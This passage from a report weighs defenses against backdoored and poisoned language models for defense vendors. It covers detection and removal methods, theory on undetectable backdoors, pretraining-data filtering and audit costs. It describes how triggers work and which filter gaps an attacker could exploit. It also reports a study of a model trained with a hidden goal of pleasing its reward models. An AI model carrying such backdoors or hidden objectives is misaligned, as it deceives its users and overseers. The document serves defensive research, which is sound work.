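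Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker backdoors hardly affected the detectors in an earlier round on question-answering models. Still, testing only for reliable backdoors would be a mistake, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, as with the agents Hu and colleagues tested.

False alarms were a persistent problem for the program. Clean models also learn shortcuts that resemble backdoors, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors sometimes flagged them. The problem is worse with language models, which are supposed to change their behavior in response to particular inputs, such as a request to switch to Spanish. When a detector finds an unusual response to an unusual phrase, someone still has to decide whether the response is malicious.

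The program didn't test models with more than 7 billion parameters, and EdgeRunner's has 20 billion. Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because of the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

Human investigators can look for problems that no scanner has a rule for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led group trained a model with the hidden goal of writing whatever it predicted the reward models in its training would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

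A defense vendor is between these two positions, because it can download an open-weight model's weights but usually not its pretraining data. This exercise was easier than finding a backdoor in one respect. The hidden goal affected many ordinary answers, so the teams didn't need to guess a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A vendor that can't tell which models have backdoors has to treat all of them, so a removal method must both remove backdoors and leave clean models usable. TrojAI combined these requirements in a fidelity score, which multiplies the share of the attack success rate that the treatment removed by the share of normal accuracy that it preserved. For example, a treatment that lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and preserves 90% of the accuracy scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A clean model's score depends only on the share of accuracy preserved.

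Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope of removing the backdoor too. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, a simple form of weight pruning left attackers with a 24% success rate. It also reduced the clean models' accuracy to 51%, which would make it useless as a routine precaution. More careful pruning targets the neurons that respond to the trigger, but the defender has to find or reconstruct the trigger first.

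Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, had more success by using clean weights. They assumed that an attacker had fine-tuned a backdoor into BERT, an early language model from Google, and that the defender could still download the original. They replaced a random selection of the suspect model's weights with the originals, then fine-tuned the mixture on a small set of clean examples. They also reset the stored numbers for the 200 words that had changed most suspiciously. The table shows average attack success rates over seven kinds of attack.

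| Text to classify | Before | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Long movie reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% |

Fine-mixing lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, but it didn't work every time. One attack on the long movie reviews still succeeded 66% of the time.

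Fine-mixing doesn't solve the defense vendor's problem, because it needs a trusted reference model. A vendor that doubts Meta's pretraining has no cleaner version of Llama to mix in, and mixing in Meta's original weights would restore any backdoor they contained. A vendor that trusts the original weights but suspects an altered copy can use the original instead, so Fine-mixing would help mainly when the vendor wants to keep something useful that a third party added.

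Latent adversarial training doesn't need a reference model. It searches for small changes to the model's activations that cause misbehavior, whereas the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* searches for prompts that do. It then trains the model to answer well despite those changes. If one of them resembles the trigger's effect on the activations, the training may weaken the backdoor even though nobody knows the trigger.

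Matsuoka reports that a targeted form of this training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without the defender knowing the trigger. The defender must still choose which bad behavior to search for. A vendor could reasonably choose insecure code or leaked prompts, but might not think to choose a subtle bias about one country's submarines.

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate a suspect model's answers to clean prompts. Since the prompts don't contain the trigger, the student should have little chance to learn the planted response. But the student must also start out clean, which is a serious obstacle for a general-purpose assistant. Training a student from scratch would require a lot of text and computing power, and an existing commercial model would have its own unvetted pretraining. Distillation could also pass on a bias that needs no trigger, because the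 bias would appear in the ordinary answers that the student imitates.

TrojAI also produced Selective Amnesia, which retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and its backdoor, then reteaches the task using a small set of correctly labeled examples. Reese and colleagues call it promising. The method seems practical for a classifier with one task, but a general-purpose language model would have to relearn much of what it learned in pretraining, which a small dataset couldn't teach it.

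A treatment that works against one attack may fail against another. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defenses from different stages of a model's life and found that a defense designed for one stage seldom worked against attacks from another. They didn't test large-scale poisoning of pretraining data, the case that matters most for a defense vendor. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods in their program can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that a model is completely clean.

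### What theory rules out

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, however good the tools become. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about a dishonest developer who trains a classifier for a customer.

The first result is that a developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a customer who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update is genuine.

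The second result is that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one, even if the customer also has the weights and the training data. But the proof applies only to certain simple models that use randomly generated features, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve.

The attacker in both proofs controls the training, as an insider might, so neither result shows that someone could poison Llama undetectably by publishing web pages. The first result matters to a customer who uses a language model through an online service, because it rules out any guarantee based on prompts alone. It doesn't rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the weights. The second result does, but it hasn't been proved for transformers, the type of network used in modern language models.

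Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a developer can build a network that ordinary gradient-based training won't change. If a whole language model were like this, a defense vendor would notice at once, because military fine-tuning would have no effect. The vendor might not notice if only the part containing the backdoor resisted training.

A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), proves that a defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. The defender doesn't need the weights or a trusted reference model, but the proof relies on the task having a simple mathematical structure, such as a correct answer that is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The defender can then work out the answer to one input from the model's answers to other inputs, which the defender picks at random so that the attacker can't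 control them.

Summarizing an intelligence report has no known structure of this kind, so the proof doesn't cover it. A vendor could still apply the general idea by having a separate program reword each prompt before the model reads it. That might remove a nonsense trigger word such as "velkarin", but any faithful rewording would preserve a trigger that is a topic, such as air defense.

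## Would training on vetted data from the start be better?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a finished model is free of planted behaviors, so a military customer might prefer to control what the model learns from the start. There are four main alternatives to fine-tuning an opaque commercial model.

| Alternative | Who chooses the pretraining data | What the customer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Military-only model trained from scratch | The military or its contractor | Everything |
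| Open-data model, such as Olmo or Apertus | A research institute | Everything |
| Commercial model with an audit | The developer | Whatever the contract allows |
| Long continued pretraining of a commercial model | The developer at first, then the vendor | Only the added text |

### The cost of computing and the cost of reading

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens like the smallest Llama 3, therefore needs

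6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

We can convert that into dollars using the records of a real training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open-data models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit. The first and longest stage of pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took 9.5 days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. That comes to about 977,000 processor-hours, with each processor averaging 300 trillion useful operations per second, including time lost to crashes. At the same speed, the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 670,000 processor-hours. At the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, it would cost about $1.3 million.

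The same arithmetic gives rough prices for other runs.

| Training run | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 117 million tokens (SALUTE's continued pretraining) | 5 | $10 |
| 8 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 89,000 | $180,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 670,000 | $1.3 million |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 5.8 million | $12 million |
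| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens (largest Llama 3) | 35 million | $70 million |

These prices cover a single successful run. Ai2's estimate of $2.75 million for its 32-billion-parameter model includes post-training but not the earlier research. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* reports that the U.S. National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded the institute $152 million to build open models and the infrastructure around them, which may be a better guide to the cost of a whole program. Even that is less than a third of the ceiling on Scale AI's Pentagon agreement, so a defense ministry could afford the computing.

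Having people read the data would be too expensive. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, reading 15 trillion tokens (about 11 trillion words) would take roughly 375,000 person-years. At $50,000 per reader per year, that would cost nearly $19 billion, about 14,000 times as much as the computing. The readers might still miss a planted behavior, because 250 poisoned pages would probably go to 250 different people, and each page could seem merely odd on its own.

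Vetting at this scale therefore means choosing sources by hand and filtering their pages with software. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They manually checked the 1,000 largest sites in the general web portion and kept only those that had licensed everything they published. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. A small team can do that much, but these checks were about copyright. A security team would have to find out who runs each site and who else can write on it, which is harder to establish.

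### What filtering can do that later fixes can't

The best evidence on filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways to produce models that know little about biological threats but are otherwise normal. One was to remove the relevant documents before pretraining, and the other was to suppress the knowledge afterward. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without.

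Their strictest filter discarded any pretraining document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. This removed 8.42% of the documents. A less strict version, used only for the last 50 billion tokens, passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained on expert-labeled examples, which restored about half of them. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or less than 1% of the computing used for training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is under $6,000.

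For the later fix, the team used circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up. The two approaches worked about equally well before the researchers tried to put the knowledge back.

- They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, while the best earlier methods had held out for a few hundred at most.
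- They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological threats. This quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

A defense vendor's harmless fine-tuning on field manuals might likewise bring back something that a commercial developer had suppressed after pretraining.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing such information. The models were small and not trained as assistants, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice.

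Whether filtering works also depends on what it is meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. A backdoor looks more like precise knowledge, since a model learns it from only a few hundred documents. Removing those documents should prevent it. But O'Brien's team could list forbidden terms because it knew the subject, and nobody can do that for an unknown trigger. The experiment therefore supports filtering for known hazards but leaves open whether filtering would stop a hidden attack.

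### A military-only model

If a model were trained purely on military text, people could read all of its training data. One person could read SALUTE's 107 million tokens of American military publications in less than three years. But by the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is only enough text for a model with about 5 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the models that vendors now fine-tune. Repeating the text helps up to a point. Kandpal and colleagues trained one of their models on some sources 16 times, though they warn that so much repetition may bring diminishing returns. Sixteen passes over SALUTE's text would still only be enough for a model with about 86 million parameters.

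Classified archives must hold far more data than SALUTE's collection, but an army would need about 140,000 times that collection to match Llama 3's training data. It would also be training on reports that weren't written to teach a model ordinary English, arithmetic or common sense.

Other official documents don't fill the gap either. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. One of these, KL3M, consists almost entirely of government documents. The model trained on it did worse on all seven tests than the model trained on the Common Pile, which mixes government documents with research papers, code, books and forums. A model trained on carefully filtered web pages did best on most of the tests, particularly those that need common sense about everyday tasks, which official documents seldom describe.

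A useful general-purpose military model would need trillions of tokens of civilian text, and the military would have to filter that text with software, as other developers do. It could still choose its sources more strictly than Meta does and keep better records. Khlaaf and colleagues point out, though, that a model built for one military purpose can be more effective at it than a general one. A small program that only sorts messages by urgency doesn't need such broad training data, and its whole training set might be small enough for people to read.

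Khlaaf's team concedes that a military-only model would still have other flaws, such as leaking its training data. Training from scratch does give the developer one way to reduce the leaks. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes open-data models from two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, trained with the Goldfish objective, which leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the error calculation during pretraining. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage, so its output tends to diverge from the original text when it starts to reproduce it. In the team's tests, this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages seen 128 times in training. The method wouldn't stop a model from revealing a secret in different words, and a vendor can't apply it retroactively to Llama's pretraining.

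Security clearances and a closed collection of text would keep out strangers who edit Wikipedia, but not insiders, whom Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, counts among the people who could plausibly poison a model. A large training project has many insiders; the Apertus paper names about 100 contributors and advisers. That list is also the sort of record of human labor that Khlaaf wants.

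### Open-data models

A vendor can download an open-data model for free, and someone else has already paid for the pretraining. The usual objection is that such models are worse. Ettinger's team compared the strongest Olmo with other open-data models and with Alibaba's Qwen 3, whose training data is secret.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | K2-V2 70B (open data) | Apertus 70B (open data) | Qwen 3 32B (secret data) |
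|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 93.8 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 86.5 |

These results need some caution because Ai2 tested its own model, and the comparison puts Apertus at a disadvantage because it doesn't reason at length before it answers. But Olmo comes fairly close to Qwen with about a sixth of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues also report that their ordinary assistant models beat Llama 3 and IBM's Granite 3.3 at comparable sizes, and vendors have built defense models on both of those families. A vendor that replaced an old Llama with a new Olmo would probably lose nothing in general ability.

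Training on vetted data from the start would mean giving up the best commercial models, which would be a considerable loss. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing center, announced Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* finds that the gap is narrowing but that weaknesses on key tasks still hold the model back. Liip, a Swiss web agency, had Apertus 1.5 running within a day in the open-source edition of its chatbot about the city of Zurich, but chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for the production edition.

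Stricter rules about sources reduce ability further. The Common Pile v0.1 describes two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, trained entirely on openly licensed text. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat older models trained with similar amounts of computing on more than half of the tests. Both Comma models were clearly behind Qwen 3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. Some of that gap is due to the amount of training, but there may not be enough openly licensed text to close it.

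### What an audit of published data can find

Ai2 publishes the roughly 6 trillion tokens it prepared for pretraining, the software that prepared them, and versions of Olmo saved during training. An Olmo customer who learns that an adversary poisoned certain websites can search the data for those pages without waiting for the developer. The customer can also search for a suspected trigger.

The search is much harder without a lead. Most of Olmo's training text comes from the same kinds of web pages and documents as other models', so strangers wrote most of it. Even the Common Pile includes wikis, GitHub comments, and two decades of chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system. An open license shows that the author allows copying, but an attacker would allow it too.

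Anyone can audit Apertus, yet its pretraining data was poisoned. Hernández-Cano and colleagues deliberately added a small number of synthetic poisoned examples so that researchers could study the effects. They describe this in their paper and have published the examples. According to Liip, version 1.5 continues the training of the 70-billion-parameter model, so it presumably retains whatever the model learned from them. Nothing suggests that the examples are dangerous, but they remained in the data through all the usual filters, and an auditor knows about them because the developers disclosed them.

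Those filters also have gaps that an attacker can find in the Apertus paper and exploit. The full data includes 1,811 languages, but the toxicity filter covers nine and quality filtering covers only the 20 with the most text. A poisoned page in a language outside those 20 would face much less scrutiny.

Open data can also depend on closed models. The Apertus team used Alibaba's Qwen to grade samples of computer code, then trained smaller models on those grades to select code for pretraining. A biased grader could have let bad code through, and nobody outside Alibaba can inspect Qwen's training data. The Common Pile's developers avoided text written by language models for legal reasons, which also gives their data cleaner provenance.

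### An auditable commercial model

A customer that wants a stronger model could ask a commercial developer for private access to its records. A useful contract would cover the list of sources with collection dates, the filtering software, samples of what the filters kept and rejected, and the right to search the full data. Keeping this confidential has an advantage over publishing it because attackers couldn't study the filters.

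Developers currently offer much less. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies say they filter harmful material from pretraining data, but that none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

The auditor would also need to verify that the developer trained on the data it showed. The auditor could take two saved versions of the model, train the earlier one on the documents that supposedly came next, and see whether the result closely matches the later one. Checking 1% of the training run this way would cost about $13,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $700,000 for the largest Llama 3 model. This would expose a developer that had shown the wrong data for the part of the run the auditor picked, but it wouldn't reveal poison in data the developer really did use.

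### Long continued pretraining

A cheaper option, in line with EdgeRunner's suggestion of deeper training, is to keep the commercial model but train it much longer on text the vendor controls. The Apertus project added 2 trillion tokens this way. Doing the same with an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $180,000, or a seventh of the price of starting over.

No one knows whether further training on 2 trillion tokens of vetted text would remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw one fade slowly over 3.6 billion tokens of clean text, and 2 trillion is more than 500 times as many. That much training could well erase a weak backdoor, but it would also erase some of what the vendor wanted to keep, unless the new text taught the same things. The customer would still have no record of the first 15 trillion tokens.

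The vendor would also need to find 2 trillion tokens of controlled text. The military doesn't have that much, so most would have to come from a collection like the Common Pile or Ai2's. A vendor that has already assembled such a collection could train a new 8-billion-parameter model for about $1 million more and have records for all of its training data. Continued pretraining makes more sense for a very large model, where starting again would cost tens of millions of dollars.

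### What governments ask for and what they are building

In May 2025, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, including foreign agencies, issued guidance on securing the data used in AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises organizations to verify the origin of data when they collect it and to carry out quality controls. Only the base model's developer was present when the pretraining data was collected. ExecutiveGov also reports that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for "secure-by-design" AI in national security.

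Hershkovitz wants agencies to require provenance controls while a dataset or model is being made, not only before deployment. He also advises them to assume that some poisoning will happen anyway and to plan for working with a model they can't fully trust.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary contains much less information than the data, and even a very open project can struggle to write a good one. *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation by the Irish research lab AIAL, gave the general information in the Apertus summary 82 out of 100 for completeness but only 48 for clarity.

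Some governments are paying for their own models, though these are civilian projects. The Swiss describe Apertus as a step toward "sovereign AI infrastructure", and the American funding for Ai2 is for science. A defense ministry could also use the open software for training larger models that Ai2 released in October 2026. A Danish national project is building on FlexOlmo, an Ai2 design that Ai2 says helps to pool expertise "without pooling sensitive data". This design might appeal to a military whose army, navy and intelligence services can't put their archives in one place.
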